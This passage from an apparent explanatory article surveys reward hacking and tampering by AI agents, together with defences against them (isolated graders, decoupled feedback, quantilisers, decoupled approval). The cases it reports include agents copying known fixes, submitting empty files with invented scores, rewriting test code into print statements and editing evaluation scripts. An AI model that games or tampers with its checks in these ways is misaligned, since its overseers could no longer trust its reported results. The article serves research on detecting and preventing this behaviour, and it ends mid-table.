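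The benchmark gave this attempt full reward because it required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged. A false statement in a handover does not change the records. In other successful attempts, Kimi said a flight would leave at 5 p.m. when the airline's data listed 11 p.m., and Mistral charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69.

The researchers read all 131 flagged airline attempts and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of the flags, depending on the model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this review didn't measure how many violations it missed. The judge was the same model as one of the agents and may have missed more of that agent's violations. The count also gives every violation equal weight, whether it is an unnecessary transfer or a wrong charge.

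*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found an even higher rate of procedural violations on the newer tau2-bench. Of 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned a perfect reward, 48 contained at least one violation. Some were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

The agents in these studies weren't necessarily trying to satisfy the check, and most of what they did wrong looks like ordinary error. But if the reward doesn't penalise such errors, training reinforces them whenever they occur in a successful attempt. If breaking a rule also makes success more likely, for example because skipping a confirmation saves a step, training will favour breaking it.

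Checking only the final state can also penalize good work. In another airline task, GPT-5 rightly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered her a new booking that the rules allowed. She agreed, but the simulation ended before GPT-5 could book the flight, and the attempt received full reward. If it had booked the flight, the reward would have been 0, because the benchmark required the database to be unchanged.

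### Answers within reach

An agent can pass an accurate check by copying the answer. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Poolside's evaluation team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped.

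SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, each restored to its state before somebody fixed a bug. But the restored copies still contained the project's full history, including later changes. An agent searched this history for words related to the task, found the original fix and displayed it.

After the team deleted the later history, it found agents looking elsewhere:

1. They tried to download the project from GitHub, where the fix was public. The team considered blocking GitHub, but the setup and scoring software needed it too.
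2. With GitHub blocked, they turned to web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, which distribute finished software. One agent tried to download a released version of a program in order to read the part it was supposed to repair.

Many tasks need internet access, so the team could not remove every source of solutions to copy. Some cases were also hard to classify. One agent, asked to reconstruct a program that draws realistic light, studied a similar program on its author's website, as software engineers often do. The team changed the instructions to explicitly ban copying solutions, which reduced copying but did not end it. The ban also established what counted as cheating.

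NIST defines cheating on evaluations by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. The same definition works for rewards, because training reinforces a copied answer whether or not the agent knew that copying was wrong.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several recent cases. The software company Cursor used a model to examine 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and other organisations, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

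The Qwen Team measured how such behaviour related to success during training. Its agent passed 60.0% of all attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Searching the project histories was not associated with a higher pass rate, probably because the team had already removed later changes from them. These figures are only correlations, though. If agents use shortcuts mainly on hard problems, attempts that use a shortcut can have a below-average pass rate even when the shortcut helps.

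The team then penalised attempts that matched known patterns of shortcut-taking, and updated the patterns as the agent changed. Averaged over three benchmarks, successes that involved a listed shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, and clean successes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone comparing only test results would have preferred the agent that cheated more. The result is weakened by the use of the same patterns both to set the penalty and to decide which successes were clean, because a success that used an unlisted shortcut would have counted as clean.

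### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Impossible tasks show whether an agent will cheat when nothing else works, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when they could do the work honestly. It gives them realistic tasks, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a server fault, in an environment that resembles common practice and where they can access scoring scripts and leftover files. The benchmark counts six kinds of exploit, including tampering. An attempt can be correct and still count as an exploit.

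In one task, agents had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, noticed one that contained the answers and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

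Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, whose rate was 0.6%, are especially useful to compare because they share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone.

This shows that later training can greatly change how often a model takes shortcuts, but not that reinforcement learning caused the change. R1-Zero also did not receive the examples of good behaviour that V3 did, which might explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning does not always lead to high rates of shortcuts either, since Thaman describes it as part of the training of the Claude models that scored 0%.

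Thaman linked tasks into chains and found that agents took more shortcuts in longer ones. The shortcut rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. The benchmark first uses hidden data at the fifth step, so agents can no longer confirm their own results, which Thaman believes makes shortcuts more attractive. But because the hidden data always came in at that step, the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of length.

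Exploit rates also rose for every model on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete without them, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. The two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance.

Thaman lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with simple changes to the environment. He restricted which files agents could read, protected the scoring files, required a strict output format, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of tasks that agents solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so agents had not needed the shortcuts to succeed.

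This is strong evidence for fixing obvious weaknesses before training. It doesn't show that the remaining 0.8% would stay small during training, because Thaman tested finished models. An agent training in the hardened environment has many chances to find exploits that still work, and it earns a reward each time it finds one.

### Whether more capable agents game more

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more, and there is good evidence on both sides. Zhong and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the original benchmarks generally cheated more on the impossible versions, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor found the same trend except in OpenAI's GPT models. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the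 same setup.

Training experiments with small models also suggest that exploiting a faulty reward requires some ability. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited a faulty programming reward 8% of the time by the end of training, while three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so 45 to 50% of the time.

By contrast, SpecBench found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results for models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Almost all models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed many more of the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that larger models trained on images and text hacked their rewards less, but the rate for the largest, with 32 billion parameters, was still 11.9% under the best conditions tested.

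Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Greater skill makes an agent less likely to need a shortcut and more likely to find one. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut whenever its honest attempt fails and it can find one that works:

| Agent | Honest attempt fails | Finds a working shortcut | Shortcuts on ordinary tasks | Shortcuts on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
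| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

On impossible tasks, the rate rises steadily with skill, as it mostly did in ImpossibleBench. On ordinary tasks, it rises and then falls. If developers give the strong agent harder tasks, so that it fails half the time again, its rate rises to 45%. SpecBench differs from both columns because its gap mostly reflects incomplete work, which becomes less common as skill improves.

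The illustration leaves out an agent's willingness to exploit the check, which depends on training. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved the most tasks and were almost equally skilled, but Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits while o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Something other than skill must explain the difference.

Reviews from autumn 2026 have not settled the question. In September, Rogero called the evidence on frequency mixed but found that more capable models use more sophisticated methods. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) considers it established that models can game their tasks, but leaves open whether they would under natural conditions. The retrieved solutions that Poolside and Cursor found are relevant to this because nobody had designed those benchmarks to tempt the agents, although the benchmarks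 were still tests and not everyday work.

### Whether checks can keep up

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward will keep working as coding agents improve. Its argument has three steps:

1. A check is only ever a stand-in for what somebody wants.
2. People can't write down everything they want, because they often notice an omission only when they see a result that exploits it.
3. Training rewards an agent for exploiting the difference between the check and the intention, so the difference grows as the agent gets better at finding it.

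The team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks as the agent changes. It also argues that each existing kind of check has a weakness. Tests are inexpensive to run and hard to exploit, but they cover little of what people want. Model judges are also inexpensive and cover more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Human experts are thorough and hard to fool, but there are too few of them to check the many attempts that training needs.

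One of the team's experiments supports the third step. When the team trained an agent on test results without penalising shortcuts, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean successes dropped sharply. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, also states that the obstacle in training such agents is often verifying what they did rather than a lack of ability.

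The opposing view starts from the observation that checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives sudoku and crosswords as examples. A finished sudoku has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes to check, however long it took to solve. Wei considers this asymmetry one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works on a wide range of tasks.

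The rules of Sudoku fully define a correct solution. For other tasks, it can be hard to write a condition that captures what people want, even when checking that condition is easy. When using a proof checker, someone still has to make sure that the theorem is the intended one. The Qwen Team is mainly concerned with writing the condition, and Wei's examples are about checking it.

Checking also gets harder when the work comes from an agent trained to pass the check. Trying a colleague's sorting program on five lists is a reasonable test, but if training selected the program because it sorted those five lists, the result is weak evidence that it can sort others. The check then has to cover every input the agent might have neglected.

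SpecBench shows that checking whether an agent has done the task can take little work. The table that an agent submitted as a compiler failed every hidden test, and running those tests took far less work than writing a compiler. But people had to write the tests first, and the tests worked because the agent had never optimised against them. Once a designer uses hidden tests as the reward, a new agent can learn to pass them without doing the task, so the designer needs new hidden tests to check for this.

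The Qwen Team's conclusion is therefore well supported for open-ended software tasks, but too broad as a claim about all rewards. A fixed check can keep working when the written condition fully defines success, as in arithmetic with known answers. The refund agent's work includes both kinds of task. The fare rules determine the right amount, so a script can check the payment however skilled the agent becomes. No rule fully defines a helpful explanation, so a judge that accurately rates explanations from today's agent may need to be replaced for the next one.

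## How agents change what the check reads

The agents described so far passed checks that worked as written. An agent can also raise its reward by changing the check itself or something the check relies on. A state check reads the same environment that the agent acts in, so a grounded reward is reliable only to the extent that the check is kept separate from the agent.

### From the state to the reward

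The refund agent's reward depends on four steps. The airline's system records the refund, a log or copy of the database gives the script access to the record, the script compares the record with the expected one, and a connection carries the result to the training program.

| Link | How the agent could alter it | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Enter a refund without paying anyone | Input |
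| The log or sensor | Change the copy that the script reads | Input |
| The checking code | Edit the script or the expected record | Reward function |
| The channel | Turn a "fail" into a "pass" before it reaches training | Reward function |

The last column uses the taxonomy of Everitt and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on reward tampering first appeared in 2019:

- **Reward function tampering** changes the rule that turns information about the state into a number, or changes the number itself.
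- **Feedback tampering** changes what people teach that rule, in systems where their ratings or corrections train it.
- **Input tampering** leaves the rule alone but gives it false information.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) lists these as three separate kinds. The 2021 paper counts feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering because both leave the wrong rule in place.

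The refund agent could tamper with feedback if its reward came from a model trained on customers' ratings. For example, it might talk customers into praising refunds they never received. Kaddour and colleagues describe a simulation of a similar problem, in which a recommendation algorithm learned to polarise users early on because it could then serve their new views more reliably.

Input tampering is harder to define, because agents often change what a sensor reads for good reasons, as when a robot turns its camera. Everitt and colleagues count such a change as tampering only if it makes the reading relate to the task-relevant facts in a way the designer did not intend. Holding a picture in front of a camera therefore counts, even though the camera accurately records the picture.

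An agent has some reason to keep a sensor accurate if the agent needs its readings for its own work. If the refund agent looks up bookings in the records that the script reads, false entries could mislead it later. A log used only to calculate the reward lacks this protection, so it needs stricter access controls.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of similar weaknesses in real tests of coding agents. In one case, a model replaced the scoring program with one that accepted every submission. In SWE-bench, an agent can include a file in its changes that overwrites the reported outcome of each test, so correct tests produce false results.

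### A grid world with a changeable rule

The 2021 paper illustrates the problem with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid that has two switches instead of word blocks. The reward at each step is

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\,D_t+\theta_{\text{rock}}\,K_t$$

where *D* and *K* are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. The designer has accidentally reversed them. Each switch changes one value between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it, and both values become correct when the agent visits the user.

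Suppose the goal area holds one diamond and two rocks. The agent earns −1 under the correct rule, 1 under the reversed rule, and 3 if it has set the values of both diamonds and rocks to +1. A standard reinforcement learning agent therefore does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. The agent tampers with the reward function if it uses a switch to change these values, and with feedback if it walks around the user to avoid a correction.

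Another version of the grid shows input tampering. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The reward rule still counts the diamonds in the agent's view correctly, even though those diamonds are fake.

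### Judging plans by the current rule

One remedy is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. A standard agent adds up the rewards that it expects to receive, including rewards from any rule it has changed along the way. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, which they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 on programs that can rewrite themselves. At time *k*, the agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to, and scores all of them with the rule in force at time *k*:

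$$\text{standard: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{current rule: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose the refund agent considers editing the script so that it accepts every attempt. A standard agent expects a reward of 1 from this plan, because the edited script will score the attempt. An agent that uses the current rule expects 0, because the unedited script would reject an attempt without a refund.

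If the rule later changes, so does the agent's goal. An agent that plans on the basis that its later actions will follow the new rule has a reason to protect the current rule, even a wrong one. In the grid, such an agent avoids both the user and the switches, and collects rocks.

Alternatively, the agent can plan as though the current rule will guide all its later actions. It then has no reason to change the rule or to prevent others from changing it. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. A designer who wants to be able to correct mistakes should prefer this version, although it does less to protect a good rule from accidental changes.

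The remedy has several limits:

- **The rule must not influence the environment directly.** If others can read the agent's rule, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **It doesn't prevent input tampering.** Today's script would accept a fake row in the refunds table as readily as a real one. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the state, but the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly.
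- **It doesn't correct a bad rule.** If today's script accepts a one-cent refund, the agent still has a reason to issue one.
- **It requires an agent that plans this way.** Ordinary policy gradient training reinforces whatever number it receives, including one from an edited script.

Developers who use ordinary training can get part of the same protection by calculating every reward with a copy of the script that the agent can't reach.

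### A practical version

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a training method. The agent learns to predict rewards from experience that contains no tampering. Afterwards, it screens new experiences as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, it learns from the experience as usual.
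2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself, and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores the behaviour of both copies using its current estimate of long-term reward.
4. It discards the experience if learning from it led to a lower score.

The researchers tested the new method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots. In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond earned +1. Ordinary agents exploited such flaws, but agents using the new method did about as well in all seven tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

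However, the method was no better than ordinary training if it had no clean data to start from. In one world, the agent had to water tomatoes, and a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket. On the robot tasks, screening made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

A simpler approach, learning the reward from clean data and never updating it, did equally well in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the learned reward contained errors. Neither approach would have fixed the boat race in CoastRunners, because an agent that has learned to value the targets would still rate hitting them repeatedly as good.

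### A check that the agent can write to

If the agent can write to the data a check reads, the check in effect becomes a self-report. For example, if the refund agent can edit the refunds table directly, it can enter the correct booking, customer, amount and card without any money moving, and earn a reward of 1 every time. Under the message design, it could earn the same reward just by writing "refund processed". The row takes a little more work to write, but it is still the agent's own statement that it issued a refund.

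Training would affect the agent in the same way, and a second script wouldn't help if it read the same table. A record is good evidence when the agent can't produce it without doing the task.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), was an early study of language models that could change their own reward. Models trained on milder forms of gaming sometimes rewrote their own reward code.

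Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also gave models this kind of access on purpose and measured how it affected their skills. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In one condition, the models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although they weren't instructed to.

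The table shows the results after training. The researchers measured cheating with the test function open to changes, and problem-solving with it locked.

| Model | Could rewrite tests during training | Cheated when it could | Solved the problem when it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

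The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of training, but their own solutions failed the new tests. After about 10 steps, they mostly returned to solving the problems. After about 25, they began to replace the tests with commands that only printed a message. The check was then literally a self-report, because text from the model had replaced the test of its program.

Cheating took over because honest work seldom earned a reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and didn't go back to rewriting tests. Llama solved fewer and did go back to rewriting tests. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, and both models returned to cheating sooner when the cap was lower.

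Penalising suspected cheating only partly reduced it. With penalties from a model judge, cheating fell to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama. The researchers' best method, which based the penalty on the model's internal activations, reduced it to 24.9% and 15.1%. They point out that restricting the agent's access to the tests is generally simpler. In their experiment, models trained this way also rarely cheated when they later had the chance.

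### Tampering in machine-learning tasks

The benchmark *RewardHackingAgents* measures how often agents tamper with the evaluation when they haven't been trained on the faulty reward. Agents had to improve a program that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of a sentence. Their instructions were to get a better score, with no mention of changing the evaluation.

The experimenters first ran a scripted attack that always tried to edit the evaluation code and read the held-out test data. They repeated it 120 times with each model under each level of protection.

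| Protection | Editing the evaluation succeeded | Reading the test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score from untouched code outside the workspace | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection therefore stopped one attack but not the other. A designer who protects only the scoring script may still let the agent see the answers.

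Without the script, agents tried to change the evaluation in about half of all runs and never tried to read the test data. Scoring with the untouched code removed any benefit from the changes, but runs took 25 to 31% longer.

The figure of one half is weak evidence about agents in general. The two models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, were small and are now old. The result also combines two types of agent, so one type may have edited the evaluation every time and the other never. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. There is stronger evidence that a trusted copy of the script protects the score, because this protection doesn't depend on why the agent made the edit.

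### Language models in the grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of classic safety tests, into text and gave them to four language models. One of the nine worlds has a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward there depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and the hidden reward depends on how many are watered.

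| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The ranking by observed reward is the reverse of the ranking by hidden reward, although the hidden rewards of the first three models are close together. Choosing the model with the highest observed reward would have selected the one that watered the fewest tomatoes.

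This does not show that the models meant to deceive the check. Their prompts described the grid and the possible actions but not the goal or the reward, so a model could have stepped onto the bucket without knowing the effect. In a different environment, a race around a track, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Çağatan and Zhao did not repeat this test in the tomato environment.

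They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters in the race, but none in the tomato world. The two largest learned to step back and forth over one rewarded square. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0. This was specification gaming rather than tampering, because the square worked as designed.

### Keeping the check out of reach

The most direct protection is to run the check on a separate machine. *BenchShield* (2026) groups the weaknesses of agent benchmarks into seven dimensions, and finds that running the check in a separate environment removes most of the exposed routes on four of them. Much of this benefit comes from simply hiding the check's files until the agent has finished and making the task files read-only. Separation doesn't help if the check reports a pass whenever something breaks, or if it tests the wrong thing.

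The designer also has to control what the check receives from the agent's machine. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a list of files to transfer for scoring, and warns that an overly broad list can include tampered inputs along with the agent's work. For the refund agent, the list can be empty, because the script needs only the airline's records.

In programming tasks, the check is harder to separate from the agent's code because it usually has to run that code, which can interfere with whatever runs beside it. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues moved the check to a separate container, an isolated environment on the same computer. The strongest attacker that could read the checking code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

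Houlamy and colleagues therefore divide the work among three places in their own system, SplitBench. The agent writes its program in one environment, a fresh environment runs it on test inputs, and a trusted grader outside both compares the outputs with the expected answers. For example, if the task is to make a small programming language return every second letter of "abcdef", the test environment reports only what the program returned, and the grader checks that against "ace". If the agent's code takes over the test environment and reports that all tests passed, it still fails because that report isn't the expected output. To fake the output, the code would first have to work out the right answer.

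The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new grader gave the same result as the original ones on 98.7% of attempts. It also rejected all 429 attacks written during the conversion, but this was guaranteed because the researchers included a converted task only if its grader rejected the attacks on it. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429.

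A later test with agents that could read the grading code is better evidence. SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts, and none of the rest succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench. Most of those that passed exploited weak tests in the original tasks, so specification gaming remains a problem even with good separation.

Records and logs need the same protection as the script. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system that treats everything in the agents' workspace as untrusted and keeps its reference answers and a log of every tool call elsewhere. A common alternative is to fingerprint the checking tools to detect changes, but this is unreliable if the fingerprinting program is also in the workspace, because the agent could have changed that program too. The refunds table should likewise be read-only for the agent, except through the refund tool.

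Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work forever, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. The July 2026 attacks by OpenAI models, which Rogero describes, are another reason not to rely on any single barrier.

This is why evidence from a party the agent doesn't control is useful. The airline's payment provider keeps its own record of each refund, which the agent can't change even if it has taken over the airline's database. The script can compare the recipient, amount and date in that record with the booking. It should request the record directly from the provider, since a copy forwarded by the agent would be another self-report. In training, where payments are usually simulated, the simulated provider needs its own machine and credentials. A customer's confirmation is weaker evidence, because the agent talks to the customer and can influence the answer.

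## What can be guaranteed when the agent can influence its feedback

Isolating a check protects a reward only while the agent cannot reach the check, and some feedback, such as a customer's rating, comes from people the agent has to talk to. Researchers have therefore studied what an agent can still learn when its actions may distort its feedback. They have proved theorems about this, each of which depends on an assumption about the distortion.

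### A decision process with a corrupt reward

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the formal version of the standard reinforcement learning loop. Their *corrupt reward* version gives each state *s* an intended reward *R\**(*s*) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees, and a corruption function *C*ₛ, which turns it into the observed reward:

$$\tilde R(s)=C_s\big(R^*(s)\big)$$

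In most states, the function may leave the reward unchanged. For the household robot in the shower, it turns every intended reward into 1.

The paper measures performance by *regret*, which is how much less intended reward an agent gets than a policy that knew the intended rewards from the start. Worst-case regret is the agent's highest regret across all possible worlds.

### Two worlds that look the same

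Suppose each customer ends up with either a refund or a travel voucher, and the agent observes a reward of 0.2 for a refund and 1 for a voucher. At least two worlds fit these observations:

| | Refund | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.2 | 1 |
| Intended reward if the channel is accurate | 0.2 | 1 |
| Intended reward if the channel reverses everything | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, however long it trains. If it gives 100 customers vouchers, it misses no points in the accurate world but 80 in the reversed one. If it gives them all refunds, it misses 80 points in the accurate world. If it tosses a coin to choose for each customer, it misses 40 points on average in either world.

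The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Take any world, and let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest total intended reward that any policy can earn there in *n* steps.
2. Build its mirror image by replacing each intended reward *r* with 1 − *r* and changing the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same.
3. A policy that earns *G* in the original world earns *n* − *G* in the mirror image, where the best policy earns *n* − *m*.
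4. The policy's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and *G* − *m* in the mirror image. The two add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more.
5. *M* − *m* is also the largest regret that any policy can have in the original world. Choose the world where it is greatest.

Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

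The theorem assumes that every pattern of corruption is possible, including a channel that reverses all rewards. A designer who wrote the refund script can usually rule out such a reversal. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict that real agents will usually do badly. But it does mean that neither a better algorithm nor more reward data can overcome corruption without an assumption about the corruption or evidence from outside the reward channel.

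The observed reward can be far from the intended one, as with the circling boat in CoastRunners, so Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the two are always close.

### Assumptions that restore learning

They assume instead that some states are known to be safe, such as those in a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt.

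This isn't enough if the agent learns about each state only by being in it. An ordinary agent settles in the state with the highest observed reward, which may be a corrupt one. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the intended reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to find out which states are corrupt. With 100 unsafe states, both kinds of agent can have an average regret of 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1, even if half the states have an intended reward of at least 0.5 and the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

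The way out is *decoupled feedback*, which in this model lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. The agent can then learn the intended reward of a state if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **A safe source**: it can learn about the state from a safe one.
- **A reliable majority**: it can learn about the state from more than 2*q* states, so that the corrupt ones can't outvote the rest.

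If at most one source can be corrupt, three are enough to find the correct answer by majority. By the same reasoning, a script that checks refunds could compare the records of the airline, the payment provider and the customer's bank and accept the result that at least two of them show, provided the agent can falsify only one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless there is no corruption. Watching a person's choices helps somewhat, but the choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Occasional careful evaluations in the laboratory can provide a safe source. Stories about good and bad behaviour can provide a majority of uncorrupted sources, because an agent can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere.

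The guarantee requires a finite number of states that the agent can explore fully, which rules out most real tasks. It also requires that corruption depend on where the agent is when it asks, not on what it asks about. A supervisor who wrongly prefers vouchers will give the same wrong answer everywhere, so the majority answer will be wrong.

### Choosing among good options at random

An agent whose only feedback is the reward can still limit the damage by optimising it less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced *quantilisers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score. A maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market, for example, would do so even if it caused a crash.

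A quantiliser picks at random from high-scoring options. In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Suppose that one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and that rewards are spread evenly enough for at least 10% of states to score 0.9 or more, 20% to score 0.8 or more, and so on. If δ is 0.968, about 32 states qualify. The agent picks the corrupt one about 3% of the time, so it earns an intended reward of at least 0.94 on average. A maximiser could end up with 0. In general, setting δ to 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), where |*S*| is the number of states, guarantees that

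$$\text{average regret}\le 1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Both rewards were 0.9 on goal squares and 0.1 on empty squares. The table shows the average intended reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, and its softmax version chooses actions partly at random.

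| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Quantilisation works when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. With four goal squares, five squares score above 0.8, which is as many as the guarantee assumes at that threshold. With one goal square, only two squares score above 0.8. The agent with the higher threshold then did almost as badly as a maximiser.

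Choosing actions at random doesn't give the same protection, because if many routes lead to the same corrupt square, the agent will often end up there. The quantiliser avoids this by choosing among destinations.

Developers face a similar choice when they draw many responses from a language model and use a judge's scores to pick one. Suppose one response in 1,000 gets a top score through a trick. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses will be a trick 63% of the time, while a random pick from the top 10% will be one about 1% of the time. But if the developer trains the model on random picks from the top 10% and repeats the process, the share of tricks can grow tenfold each round, from 0.1% to 1% and then 10%.

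*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where stronger selection first raises the true reward and then lowers it. It proposes hedging, which balances a high score against staying close to the model's usual output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of responses that are unusual for the model.

### Decoupled approval

Quantilisation limits the loss from corruption but does not reduce the agent's incentive to corrupt its feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove that incentive.

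Their method uses *approval*, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore doesn't add up future rewards and only has to learn which action gets the highest rating in each state. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws an action from its policy and, independently, a second action from the same policy, called the query.
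3. It carries out the first action, while the supervisor rates the query.
4. Training changes the probability of the query according to the rating that arrives.

If the query were always the same as the action taken, this would be ordinary policy gradient training on approval.

Suppose the supervisor approves useful work at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but pressing the button adds 5 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and the button earns 5, so the agent learns to press it. With decoupled approval, there are four possible combinations:

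| Action taken | Query | Rating that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
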